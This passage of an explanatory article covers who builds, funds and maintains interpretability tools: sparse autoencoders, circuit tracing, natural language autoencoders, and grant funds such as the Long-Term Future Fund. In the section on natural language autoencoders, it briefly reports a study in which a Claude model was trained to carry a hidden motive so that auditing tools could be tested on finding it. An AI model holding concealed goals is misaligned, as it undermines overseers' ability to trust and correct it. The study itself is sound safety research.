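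Marks, whose postdoctoral position at Northeastern was funded by Open Philanthropy in 2023, objected that the experiment tested the wrong thing. Even a perfect autoencoder, which split activations into clear concepts and missed nothing, might not beat an ordinary probe at this task. If so, the result was weak evidence about autoencoders and better evidence about whether classifying prompts needs interpretability at all. Marks thought a fairer test would let a person read the features and rule out the irrelevant ones, because readable features are the one thing an autoencoder offers that a probe doesn't.

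I find that criticism of the experiment convincing, but it is a weaker objection to the decision. A member of the DeepMind team replied that they had also changed their minds because attempts at other practical tasks had failed, known defects such as feature absorption had accumulated, and the few successes looked contrived. If the method were as good as people had hoped, it should have been easier to find a use where it clearly beat other methods. Smith and colleagues still expected autoencoders to be good for exploring a model's puzzling behaviour, but they suspected that the field had put too much into them.

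They also suggested looking for much cheaper ways to train autoencoders, even if they lost some quality. Less than nine months later, Google DeepMind published what it believed was the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI lab.

The team had stopped trying to improve the method, but it could still use existing code to apply the method to newer models, as it did for Gemma Scope 2. The technical paper, dated 16 September 2025, has six authors, and Callum McDougall did most of the work, so the project took fewer people than the first Gemma Scope. The release also reflects some of the criticism. A new training technique reduces feature absorption, and the cross-layer transcoders follow work by Anthropic that had made tracing calculations look more promising. In the announcement, the team acknowledged the lower priority and said it still hoped the tools would be useful to others.

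More worrying for anyone who depends on these releases, one team's opinion of a technique could have ended them. Google had not promised a second suite, and after March 2025 an outsider would have had good reason not to expect one. The second suite mattered a lot to some users. The ARENA course, for example, planned to rewrite its teaching material around Gemma Scope 2.

### When the next Gemma appears

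Finished weights need little upkeep. They are files on Hugging Face that will work as long as Gemma 3 is available and somebody maintains software that can load them. Google relies on SAELens for that software, and its own pages already show some neglect. On *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, the download page for the four-billion-parameter chat model, the sample code tries to load an autoencoder at layer 12, but the folder it specifies covers layers 9, 17, 22 and 29. A user who runs the code will probably get an error. Layer 12 belongs to the set for the 270-million-parameter model, which the page also names by mistake, so someone evidently copied the text from there. The page lists one contact, McDougall.

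New models are a bigger problem. Lieberum and colleagues found that the first suite's autoencoders, trained on the base version of Gemma 2, worked almost as well on the chat version. But they can't be carried over to a new generation of models, and Google has taken longer to replace them each time. Gemma Scope came out about a month after the main Gemma 2 models, and Gemma Scope 2 about nine months after Gemma 3. Google's documentation now offers suites for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, but the company does not appear to have released one for Gemma 4.

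Outsiders have started to fill the gap. Neuronpedia credits autoencoders for Gemma 4 to David Chanin, who maintains SAELens. His only known grant for that work was the $6,800 from Nanda. He could make the autoencoders on a small budget because a single one is cheap to train. When training an autoencoder with 131,000 features, Google's team could process 4,096 tokens in 45 milliseconds on eight of its older chips. At that speed, eight billion tokens take about a day. The same work would cost around $100 on a rented H100, plus at most $300 to produce the activations from a nine-billion-parameter model. Someone training only one autoencoder can use the activations as they are produced, without storing them.

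A few layers at that price will be enough for researchers who want features for steering or for investigating a particular behaviour. Google advises them to start with the four selected layers of each model. Tracing a calculation requires transcoders for every layer, and even one modest set for a 62-layer model would cost thousands of dollars, not including the cost of trying several settings or labelling the features. Multi-layer models would cost even more.

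## Releases by Anthropic, OpenAI, Goodfire and Alibaba

Google could give away autoencoders for Gemma because anyone can download Gemma. Anthropic keeps the parameters of its Claude models private, so autoencoders for Claude would be useless outside the company. Its researchers have mostly shared methods instead. They develop a method on Claude, then publish code that applies it to other companies' open-weight models. The best-documented case is circuit-tracer, a library released on 29 May 2025 for tracing how features lead to an answer.

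### What circuit-tracer produces

A feature dashboard shows what one feature responds to, while circuit-tracer shows how features combine by drawing an attribution graph. The nodes are the words of the prompt, the features active on it and the most likely next words. Each arrow shows how much one node contributed to another.

The library needs a transcoder for the MLP in every layer. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, use a method that Anthropic had published earlier that year. They run the model on a prompt and then treat the attention patterns and normalisation factors from that run as fixed. With those fixed, the input to any feature $t$ is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes:

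$$a_t = \sum_s z_s\,\big(e_t^\top J_{s\to t}\,d_s\big) + \text{constant}$$

Here $z_s$ is the activation of an earlier feature $s$, and $d_s$ is the direction it writes. The target feature $t$ reads along $e_t$, and $J_{s\to t}$ is the fixed map from $s$ to $t$. Each term is the weight of one arrow. A single backward pass, the calculation normally used to get gradients, gives the weights of all the arrows into one feature. Some earlier methods switched off each active feature in turn and reran the model each time.

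Transcoders are imperfect copies, so the graph also has error nodes for whatever they miss.

Hanna and colleagues tried the library on the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 completes with "Austin". The graph contained a group of Texas features between Dallas and Austin, which suggests that the model first identifies the state and then its capital. To test this, they multiplied the Texas features by −4 and amplified a group of California features. The model's top answer changed from Austin, at 44%, to Sacramento, at 30%. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, suppressed only the Texas features and got Albany, the capital of New York. The model apparently still had the information that the answer should be a state capital, but not which state.

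A graph explains one prompt at a time. *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath et al., 2025) notes that a graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds numbers in general. It also can't explain why an attention head attended to one word rather than another, because the method takes the attention patterns as given. In many graphs, the error nodes are too large to follow the important steps.

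### Who wrote it, and who looks after it

According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the library as participants in Anthropic's Fellows research programme. Anthropic researchers Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey mentored them. Decode Research built the version on Neuronpedia, and the first Gemma graphs used Google's transcoders from Gemma Scope. The paper lists Hanna's affiliation as the University of Amsterdam and acknowledges the Fellows programme's support, but does not state how much the programme paid.

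The two Anthropic Fellows and their mentors also trained transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B and for Qwen 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The largest model in earlier open-source work on such graphs had two billion.

Visitors to Neuronpedia made almost 5,000 graphs in the first two weeks, according to Lin's *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (2025). By early August, Lindsey and colleagues put the total at over 7,000. The rate therefore fell from roughly 330 graphs a day to about 40, unless the later count was already old when they published it. Curiosity probably drove much of the early traffic. The later figure excludes graphs made by people who ran the library on their own machines.

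Version 0.3.0 of circuit-tracer, released on 8 January 2026, added nnsight. Earlier published versions ran only on models that TransformerLens supported. With nnsight, circuit-tracer can run on almost any language model on Hugging Face, as long as someone has trained transcoders for that model and written a short file listing where its parts are. The change let Neuronpedia draw graphs for Gemma 3 using the transcoders from Gemma Scope 2. The nnsight version was slower than the TransformerLens version and used more memory.

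Chanin and colleagues credit three people with extending the tool, which began at Anthropic: Hanna, a university researcher; Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman, a federally funded engineer on the nnsight team at Northeastern; and David Chanin, who maintains SAELens, a charity-funded library. None of them appears to have been on Anthropic's staff.

Six days later, version 0.3.1 fixed a mistake in the error nodes. Some transcoders have a skip connection, an extra path $W_{skip}\,x$ that carries the layer's input straight to its output. The true error is the layer's real output $y$ minus everything the transcoder predicts, but the library had left out the extra path:

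$$\text{correct: } y - (W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec} + W_{skip}\,x) \qquad \text{before: } y - (W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec})$$

The error nodes and the arrows leaving them therefore came out too large in some graphs for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3. Readers would have concluded that the transcoders explained less of the model than they did. Silent errors like this one are likely to be caught only if someone maintains the library.

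According to its release notes of 23 February 2026, the *circuit-tracer* library was now "officially part of decode research". Responsibility for it had passed to a small non-profit funded by grants less than nine months after Anthropic launched it. Outsiders kept contributing, including Zheng Zhao, who worked with a team at Meta that had trained its own transcoders for a Llama model and helped add support for those transcoders in April. In July, Neuronpedia thanked Hanna for keeping the library up to date. No public source shows who, if anyone, pays Hanna for this work.

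Upkeep still seems limited, because Decode does not publish the *circuit-tracer* package on PyPI, the public index from which most Python users install software. The package there comes from a copy of the code belonging to a user named Caerii. It shows no sign of problems, but people who install it depend on Caerii to pass on Decode's fixes.

### Anthropic's releases in 2026

Anthropic has since published several more tools with Neuronpedia, and they differ in how much work they leave to other people.

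Natural language autoencoders came with the most. A natural language autoencoder turns an activation into a few sentences instead of a list of features. One copy of the model learns to describe an activation $h$ in words, and a second copy learns to rebuild the activation from the words alone:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; \text{description} \;\rightarrow\; \hat{h}$$

Training rewards descriptions that lead to an accurate $\hat{h}$. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. Automated investigators found the motive 12% to 15% of the time with the descriptions, and less than 3% with other interpretability tools. The descriptions can be wrong, and sometimes include details that were never in the text.

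Anthropic released the training code and trained autoencoders for several open models. Decode runs two of them, for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, and pays for the computers unless the two companies have an unannounced arrangement. Each activation takes hundreds of words to describe, so running the autoencoders is expensive. Lin and Chanin's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives a free limit of 120 requests an hour, each covering up to 16 tokens, so one user could have the server generate several hundred thousand tokens an hour. Just loading Llama and the copy that describes its activations takes about 280 gigabytes of memory, or four large A100s. At the hourly rate of $1.19 per A100 that Decode's researchers budgeted in 2024, that would cost about $3,500 a month.

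HeadVis, from May 2026, is a viewer that shows the texts on which an attention head is most active and the earlier words it attends to. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (*HeadVis*, 2026) used it to find a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that does three unrelated jobs: tracking line width, joining the pieces of long words, and linking the two parts of a year such as 1776, which the model receives as "1" and "776".

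The full version of Anthropic's *headvis* tool has a web interface, a script that prepares the data and a server for live requests. Anthropic published the interface, but for the script and server it released only outlines of what the code should do. In the instructions, Anthropic suggests having Claude Code, its coding agent, write the missing code from these outlines. It also says there that the code is "not maintained and not accepting contributions".

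Publishing a tool this way costs a company little, and coding agents have made it more reasonable. A laboratory that wants HeadVis for one model can probably have it working in an afternoon. But if a hundred laboratories do that, there will be a hundred versions to check. Decode built one version for all 37 models in its browser, about five weeks after Anthropic's paper.

The Jacobian lens followed in July. It gives a quick reading of the words that an activation inclines the model to say, either now or later. For an activation $h$ in layer $l$, the formula in the instructions for *jacobian-lens* is

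$$\text{lens}_l(h) = \text{unembed}(J_l\,h), \qquad J_l = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_l}\right]$$

$J_l$ is the average effect that a small change in layer $l$ has on the final layer, measured over ordinary text. The last step turns the result into a ranked list of words. When Neuronpedia asked a Qwen model how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spiders" topped the list before the model answered, although the word was not in the question.

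Anthropic's code has the same notice that it is unmaintained, and it doesn't include lenses for particular models. Neuronpedia provides lenses for 36 models, up to Llama 70B. Fitting a lens is a much smaller job than training an autoencoder. Anthropic fitted each lens on 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, whereas the Gemma Scope team used billions of tokens to train a single autoencoder.

Anthropic has given code, some trained weights and staff time. Lin wrote in August 2025 that the company had "expended significant time" helping other groups understand its circuit-tracing work and implement it properly. This help is valuable because the method has many steps and is easy to get subtly wrong. It is less clear whether Anthropic has also given money. Neuronpedia lists Anthropic as a supporter but gives no amount, and Anthropic's announcements of the joint releases don't mention a payment.

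### OpenAI, Alibaba and a university in Shanghai

OpenAI's oldest contribution of this kind on Neuronpedia is a set of autoencoders for GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019. Researchers have also used autoencoders to find features in GPT-4, but OpenAI keeps GPT-4's parameters private, so it has the same problem as Anthropic. Releasing autoencoders for an old model that anyone can download is one way around this problem.

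A later release avoided the problem by training new models for interpretability research. In a weight-sparse transformer, most connections are set to zero, so each neuron affects only a few others and people can trace a calculation by hand. OpenAI published such models with code to run them and a viewer, and it hosts the viewer's data on its own storage, according to OpenAI's *Circuit Sparsity Visualizer and Models*.

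Decode then found that its usual dashboards didn't suit the model on its site, which had learned only from Python code. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) describe three changes they had to make. They designed a dashboard that shows negative activations as well as positive ones, because both carry meaning in this model. They replaced a labelling method that kept producing phrases like "snippets of code". They also simplified a set of Python programs, removing words the model had never seen. OpenAI collaborated on the release, but Decode did much of the work of making OpenAI's model readable.

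Alibaba's Qwen Scope is closer to Gemma Scope because Alibaba trained autoencoders for its own open-weight models. Neuronpedia hosts three of them, each for one middle layer of a Qwen 3.5 model. The models have between 2 billion and 27 billion parameters. Chanin added support for loading the autoencoders to SAELens, and Decode produced the labels.

The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University in Shanghai, not Meta, made Llama Scope, the best-known set of autoencoders for Meta's Llama models. The team trained autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B and later for a version of that model that DeepSeek had adapted for reasoning. It has also extended circuit tracing to attention, so that a graph can show why an attention head gave weight to a particular word. A university group can therefore both train autoencoders and do interpretability research, at least for a model of eight billion parameters.

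### What Goodfire published and what it described

Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability tools, has released a few trained artefacts, including an autoencoder for Llama 3.3 70B that Neuronpedia's *Llama3.3-70B-IT* dates to February 2025. It has also published the autoencoder behind an image-editing tool, as it announced in *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents*.

Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, from February 2026, explains how the company collected activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. Ordinary hooks were too slow, so Goodfire's engineers modified SGLang, a free program for serving large models.

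SGLang gets its speed by mixing many users' texts together and cutting long ones into pieces, which makes it hard to match activations to their texts. Goodfire's version copies each activation to a spare area of GPU memory so the model can keep running. A separate process moves the copies to disk, works out which text each one came from and puts the pieces back in order. One machine with eight GPUs could process 14,000 tokens a second. Ten such machines could collect three billion activations in about six hours, whereas a simpler approach would have taken most of a week.

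At $3 per GPU-hour, the price assumed above for Gemma Scope, six hours on 80 GPUs costs about $1,400, and a full week would cost about $40,000. Many research groups could afford six hours but few could afford a week, so the modified program would be worth more to them than another set of weights. The post explains the design in useful detail but does not announce the release of the code or of the autoencoder that Goodfire trained on the results. According to Lindsey and colleagues, Goodfire also built its own version of Anthropic's circuit tracing "internally". EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published its version.

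Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* helps explain the difference. Investors led by Menlo Ventures gave the company $50 million less than a year after its founding, to expand its research and build a commercial platform called Ember. That is more than five times the NSF award for NDIF and roughly 100 times what Decode's projects had received by late 2024. Investors who put in that much expect a product that customers can't get for free. A company can release a single autoencoder to advertise such a product, but it would give away much of the product if it released its fast infrastructure too.

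Anthropic was one of the investors, though the announcement doesn't include its share of the funding. The investment funded interpretability outside the company, and Anthropic now owns a stake in the business that received it.

### Do companies leave the upkeep to others?

| Type of release | From companies | From universities, non-profits and individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Code for a paper | HeadVis, Jacobian lens, OpenAI's sparse-model viewer | EleutherAI's circuit-tracing library |
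| Trained artefacts | Gemma Scope, Qwen Scope, natural language autoencoders, OpenAI's GPT-2 autoencoders, Goodfire's autoencoders | Llama Scope, Chanin's autoencoders for Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 |
| Maintained software | circuit-tracer, until February 2026 | circuit-tracer since then, SAELens, TransformerLens, nnsight |
| Hosted service | Anthropic's HeadVis demo, data for OpenAI's viewer | Neuronpedia, NDIF |

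The companies' entries are mostly in the top two rows, which fits the idea that companies publish finished work and leave upkeep and hosting to others. But the table exaggerates this pattern. Most of these releases are included because Neuronpedia lists them, which makes them likely to be hosted there too. The table could easily omit a company that hosts and maintains a tool well on its own website.

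There are also several counterexamples. Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), most of them at Meta, published the LM Transparency Tool, a working program for tracing a prediction back through a model, although publishing it did not commit Meta to maintaining it. Anthropic's code for natural language autoencoders seems more open to improvement than its other 2026 releases, since Lin and Chanin invite people to submit changes. Companies also provide computing. Anyone can run circuit-tracer with a small Gemma model on free GPUs from Google's Colab service. Modal, which rents out computers, donated the computing for two of Chanin's Qwen autoencoders (Lin and Chanin, 2026, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*).

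Hugging Face is the biggest exception, since nearly every tool in the table relies on its Transformers library or the weights it stores. But Transformers has a huge number of commercial users, almost none of whom need to read a model's activations. Companies maintain free software when their own business depends on it, but few yet depend on a library for drawing attribution graphs. The pattern therefore holds best for software that only interpretability researchers use.

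Decode has been taking over that software piece by piece. Its interp-engine now runs circuit tracing, natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens on Neuronpedia. As long as Decode can fund its work, this makes Anthropic's notices about unmaintained code less of a problem for researchers.

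## The grant funds behind the tools and the closure of the Long-Term Future Fund

Decode needs funding to keep taking over software that companies leave behind, and most of its known funders are charitable. Five charitable funders recur in the history of these tools. They differ in the size of their grants, who decides on them and how much of the reasoning is public.

| Funder | Where the money comes from | Average grant | What it publishes |
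|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund | Individual donors and, at least in 2022 and 2023, Open Philanthropy | Under $43,000 | Most grants, with longer explanations of a few |
| Manifund's regrantors | Donors whom its list of grants doesn't name | About $14,000 | Every grant, often with the regrantor's reasons |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Mainly Jaan Tallinn | About $390,000 | Most recipients and amounts, and how it calculated them |
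| AISTOF | A pool of private donors | About $100,000 through Manifund | Its grants through Manifund |
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz | About $1.8 million | Many grants, often with a paragraph on the purpose |

These averages cover all kinds of work, and very little of the money went to software. The figures for the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Coefficient Giving are based on the 2025 totals in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, some of which are estimates.

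### How each funder decides

The Long-Term Future Fund took applications from anyone. Between May 2023 and March 2024 its managers approved 159 of 825 applications, or 19%, as Zhang and colleagues report. Stipends often ran for six months or a year, so a maintainer who lived on them had to keep applying. The fund did renew some. It paid Logan Smith $40,000 every six months for two years, and Smith's team used the time partly to show that sparse autoencoders could find interpretable directions in language models. SAELens exists because that method caught on, so the fund helped to create the demand for it. (A senior researcher told the fund that Anthropic's similar work, published at about the same time, was much more valuable.)

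The fund's managers found infrastructure hard to judge. Alignment Ecosystem Development, a non-profit that has built or maintained about 15 websites and other resources for people in AI safety, applied for a year's funding. One manager strongly supported the grant, while two others who studied it doubted that it met the fund's standard. Oliver Habryka wasn't especially keen on any single project, but he had heard of many people the group had helped, and he thought that good infrastructure work often helps in diffuse ways that are hard to document. The managers voted, and the fund paid $99,330.

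The fund generally leaned towards making a grant when one manager was very excited and the others were neutral. It was looking for occasional large successes, and saw one manager's enthusiasm as a better sign of those than general agreement. A request to maintain a software library is more likely to get mild approval from everyone, which counts for little under that approach.

Manifund's regrantors can make grants without persuading a committee. By mid-2026, according to Manifund, 22 regrantors had made 331 grants worth $5.1 million. In the cycle that began in spring 2025, they gave away $2.0 million, of which TransformerLens and SAELens together received about $25,000, or a little over 1%. A feature film about people gradually losing power to AI received $100,000. Regrantors gave more to another shared software project, with $50,000 for Inspect Evals, an open collection of tests for AI models,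 and $20,000 for three months of programming on Inspect, the framework that runs those tests. No rule stops regrantors from funding maintenance, but a tool gets money only if one of them happens to care about it.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund calls itself a "virtual fund" because it organises applications and evaluations for donors who then make the grants. Its evaluators estimate how much good additional money would do at each organisation, and the fund calculates its recommendations from those estimates. In principle this suits maintenance well, because a library might have no maintainer without the first $60,000, while the next $60,000 would matter much less.

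However, only a speculation grant guarantees that an application is eligible for the round. Individual grantors make these grants from budgets provided for the purpose. According to the *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one.

AISTOF, which JueYan Zhang has run since September 2023, depends even more on personal contact. An unfinished profile by Manifold Markets (2025), which its writers now call out of date, described a fund with no application process, where either Zhang or the project might make the first approach. According to Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund*, the fund has raised more than $30 million and made more than 150 grants. About $4.6 million of that money went to 46 projects through Manifund.

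Coefficient Giving is a much larger funder. According to the bulletin, it has 70 staff working on AI safety, and they usually find grants through their own research. Large grants make sense for a funder like this because small ones take nearly as much work to assess. If an assessment took a hypothetical $5,000 of staff time, it would add 10% to the cost of a $50,000 stipend but only 0.3% to the cost of a $1.8 million grant.

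### Two fortunes behind several funds

Much of these funders' money comes from two fortunes, so a project supported by four or five of them has spread its risk less than it appears. The Survival and Flourishing Fund started in 2019 with roughly $2 million from Tallinn's donations. He is also the funder of its 2026 round, in which the fund expects to distribute $20 million to $40 million.

Moskovitz and Tuna's money reached the tools through Open Philanthropy's direct grants and through the Long-Term Future Fund, which got about 45% of its money from Open Philanthropy in 2022. In 2023 Open Philanthropy offered to match gifts from the fund's small donors two to one, up to $3.5 million, and donors claimed the whole match. If the $3.5 million was Open Philanthropy's own share, it equalled about two thirds of the $5.36 million that the fund paid out between May 2023 and March 2024. Bryce Meyer's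 first stipend for interpretability tools dates from those months, so Open Philanthropy may well have paid for part of it without selecting the grant. Zhang and colleagues say the fund had been distancing itself from Open Philanthropy since August 2023, to make both the fund and its grantees more independent.

AISTOF has a broader donor base, which Manifold Markets described as people who give between $100,000 and $10 million a year. But the same people are involved in several funds. AISTOF's manager is also a speculation grantor for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to Schmidt Sciences' page *JueYan Zhang*, so one person's opinion can affect a project's chances at both.

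In 2026 Habryka brought several of these donors together on a new platform. Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) tentatively lists the funders for the first round, with about $24 million between them. Tallinn planned to give $10 million, provided that others gave as much, and Moskovitz about $5 million, which together make up roughly 62% of the total. The Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, both headed by Caleb Parikh, planned to give about $2 million each. Most of the rest would come from two anonymous donors.

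The platform has a rule for sharing costs. When several funders want to support the same project, each pays in proportion to its budget $B$ for the round:

$$\text{share}_i = \frac{B_i}{\sum_j B_j}$$

The sum includes only the funders who want the project to receive that much. If Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund all wanted a maintainer to receive $60,000 for a year, Tallinn would pay about $35,300, Moskovitz $17,600 and the fund $7,100.

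This addresses free-riding on shared tools, which happens among funders as well as users. Everyone who pays for interpretability research benefits when somebody else pays for the library. As Lightcone Commons puts it, "everyone wants to be last", because a donor who waits may be able to spend the money on something else. Splitting the cost reduces the reward for waiting but doesn't remove it, since a funder can still leave the library off its list and hope that the others include it.

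Evaluators receive 2% of the money that funders direct through them. A $60,000 maintenance grant would earn an evaluator $1,200 and a $1 million grant would earn $20,000, even if both took the same time to investigate. The fee therefore gives evaluators little reason to look at small projects, though those who care about their reputations may do so anyway.

Tallinn and Moskovitz have funded this field for years, and neither needs a commercial return from a library. Relying on their two fortunes is risky, though, because both could shrink at once. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that both men's money is heavily exposed to AI, and asks what would happen if the leading laboratories lost 80% of their value within two years. One commenter put the chance of that at 10% or more. Another suggested that a crash might not matter much, because funding would be worth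 less in that world. That argument is weaker for maintenance, since researchers would still be using the libraries after a crash.

### Research grants that partly bought tools and teaching

Open Philanthropy's largest grants to interpretability groups paid for people's time over several years. It recommended $2,642,273 over four years to EleutherAI so that Nora Belrose could study interpretability and hire other researchers. The grant averages about $660,000 a year and runs longer than any known grant to TransformerLens or Decode. Open Philanthropy also recommended $737,000 over two years to the Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group, led by Atticus Geiger. Good Ventures' *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group* dates that award to September 2024.

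The Geiger grant was to pay for research, a mentorship programme and open-source course materials on mechanistic interpretability. Like software libraries, course materials are a public good and need upkeep, because exercises break when the software they use changes.

The EleutherAI grant notice mentions only research and hiring. EleutherAI's circuit-tracing library is the kind of software a research team like this writes, but the notice doesn't establish that the grant paid for it. It is also unclear whether the grants to David Bau's laboratory paid for its software.

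Research grants put tool development in the hands of people who use the software daily and know when its results look wrong. Four years of funding is also long enough to hire someone properly. The arrangement works less well once the grant ends or the team's interests change, because a research group has no obligation to answer strangers' bug reports. The two grants total about $3.4 million, or 50 times the documented upkeep grants for TransformerLens. Even a tenth of that, if spent on shared code, would be five times what the library's maintainers are known to have received.

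### Why the Long-Term Future Fund closed

On 11 August 2026, EA Funds announced that the Long-Term Future Fund was closing and that a new fund would take over much of its area (*Transformative AI Fund*, 2026). The old fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. It still had about $3.7 million, so a lack of money didn't force the decision.

Parikh's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) explains that the fund's managers wanted to stop running it. In 2017 few others made grants in AI safety, but several funders now run large programmes for technical research and career changes. Parikh and some colleagues also had other work that seemed more valuable, including Habryka's new platform. Parikh had come to doubt that full-time grantmaking produces good judgement, because people who only read applications lose touch with the work they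 assess. The fund had therefore relied on managers who spent most of their time on research or running organisations.

Another reason directly affects people like Meyer. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which houses EA Funds, found some of the fund's grants legally awkward, and Parikh's examples include grants to individuals. These awkward grants took a disproportionate amount of time, and Parikh had begun to take the difficulties into account when choosing what to consider. The new fund belongs to the same organisation but can still pay individuals, and Parikh understands that the organisation is working on simpler procedures. Parikh was writing personally and noted that other managers might disagree with parts of the account.

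Parikh argued against handing the fund's name to a new team, because its record reflected the judgement of particular people and their successors should earn their own. About $2.8 million of the remaining money was to go to existing applicants and projects chosen with the old managers' involvement, mainly through Lightcone Commons, and $0.9 million to the new fund. Lightcone waived its fees on the transfer to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. A reader replied that the bigger issue was that many recipients in such a small field would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them.

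Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) explains that the charity had relied on two funds to distribute donations for reducing catastrophic risks, the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund, and that both were closing. Giving What We Can asked eight possible replacements to undergo evaluation, and only a nuclear weapons fund was ready. The charity expected to hold at least part of the money donated from October 2026 onward until it finished more evaluations in early 2027. Small donations like these were the part of the Long-Term Future Fund's income that depended least on Tallinn and Moskovitz.

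Meanwhile, total funding was growing quickly. The bulletin's estimates for 2026 add up to about $1.8 billion, more than three times its total for 2025, although it counts some money twice. Coefficient Giving accounts for $1 billion of that, and the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing to AI safety in 2025, accounts for $250 million.

### Whether a fund for new projects can pay for old tools

The Transformative AI Fund started with about $1 million and a full-time head, Lowe Lundin. It funds early-stage work, typically with less than $150,000, and expects grants above $300,000 to be rare. Applications are always open, so people can still apply without an introduction, which Parikh valued in the old fund. The new fund planned to publish its first quarterly report before the end of 2026.

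The fund's usual grant limit would suit maintainers, since it is well above both the documented stipends for TransformerLens and the less certain $90,000 for a year's maintenance. Its approach to funding suits them less well, because it expects most grants to achieve little and a few to succeed so well that they justify the rest.

Maintenance can have more predictable results than new projects. In a hypothetical example, a fund can spend $100,000 on a new project with a 5% chance of producing $4 million worth of benefit, or on maintaining a popular library, which is certain to preserve $200,000 worth. Both have an expected value of $200,000, so a fund that went strictly by expected value would be indifferent between them. A fund looking for its next great success would choose the new project, because the library has already succeeded and maintenance would only preserve its benefits.

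The fund defends its approach by saying that existing organisations may apply if they have a new project, and that institutional funders already serve established organisations. Allowing applications for new projects helps maintainers who are planning a large change. Meyer's rewrite of TransformerLens and Decode's engine could have qualified, but a year of reviewing other people's pull requests probably could not have. If maintainers can get money only for something new, they have a reason to keep rebuilding their software, and each rebuild gives them an old version to support as well.

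The second point is true of organisations large enough for Coefficient Giving to notice. TransformerLens apparently has no organisation behind it, and a request for $60,000 a year is far below a $1.8 million average. The project is too small for the funders that support established work and too old for the one that makes small grants.

The closure of the Long-Term Future Fund probably did less damage than it might seem. By 2024 the fund had become stricter about mechanistic interpretability, and none of its known grants to these tools came later. Other sources remain open. Lightcone Commons has no stated preference for new projects, and its evaluators can recommend anyone, including people who haven't applied. The AI Alignment Foundation accepts applications all year and lists engineers developing mechanistic interpretability tools among the people it supports.

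A maintainer who runs out of money between rounds could still be in trouble. Anyone who applied to Lightcone Commons after 23 August 2026 had to wait up to five months for an answer, until about 23 January 2027. Johnny Lin was paying for Neuronpedia himself within about seven months of its first grant. Lightcone Commons has a partial remedy, in which a funder gives a trusted person a budget for immediate grants. If that person advances a project $10,000, the first $10,000 the project wins in the next round goes back into the budget. Maintainers who know such a person could use an advance to cover a gap in funding.

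One fund in biology prefers old tools. On 30 November 2026, Open Source for Science Fund's *Meet Our Inaugural Cohort* (2026) announced $10.1 million over two years for 18 projects, among them some of the most widely used open software in the life sciences. Each project gets an average of about $280,000 a year, slightly more than the $250,000 Lin thought would barely keep Neuronpedia running in 2024. The fund wants its money to produce new capabilities as well as support existing code. It says millions of scientists rely on the software it supports. Interpretability tools have far fewer users, so an equally generous fund would be harder to justify by the number of people it helps, but supporting TransformerLens, SAELens, Neuronpedia and nnsight at the same rate would take only $1.1 million a year.

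## Whether companies or governments would have paid instead

A bill of $1.1 million a year for four tools would be small for a technology company or a federal agency. Companies and the US government have paid to build several of the tools, but among these cases only the government has committed to years of upkeep.

| Tool | First builder | Who paid to build it | Who pays for upkeep | Known yearly cost | Lapse |
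|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Neel Nanda | Unclear; perhaps part of a $70,000 research grant from Open Philanthropy | Long-Term Future Fund, then Manifund regrantors; unknown since 2026 | $60,000 to $100,000 at the rates of Bryce Meyer's stipends | Periods with no known funding; change of maintainer in February 2026 |
| SAELens | Joseph Bloom | No separate record | Decode's donors, including $6,800 from Nanda's regranting budget | Not published | Both early researchers had left or planned to leave by 2025 |
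| Neuronpedia | Johnny Lin | Lin, then $27,500 in small grants | Mostly charitable funds | $250,000 in the 2024 budget | February 2024, when Lin paid personally |
| nnsight and NDIF | Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues | Probably university and research funds, then the NSF | The NSF, until April 2028 | $2.25 million on average | None known |
| circuit-tracer | Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski | Anthropic's Fellows programme | Decode, since February 2026 | Not published | Anthropic passed it on within nine months |
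| Gemma Scope | Google DeepMind | Google | Google for the files; Decode for dashboards and loading software | None; the first suite cost perhaps $1.5 million, once | No suite for Gemma 4 |

The yearly costs are not directly comparable because they cover very different amounts of work. A list of who paid also does not show who would have paid if the donors had not.

### Why 500 users do not hire a maintainer

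Economists have a simple test for this. Suppose a tool costs $C$ a year to maintain and is worth $b_i$ a year to user $i$. It is worth having, but no user will pay for it alone, when

$$\max_i b_i \;<\; C \;<\; \sum_i b_i$$

Even the user who gains most from the tool would lose money by paying its full cost, although all the users together gain more than it costs.

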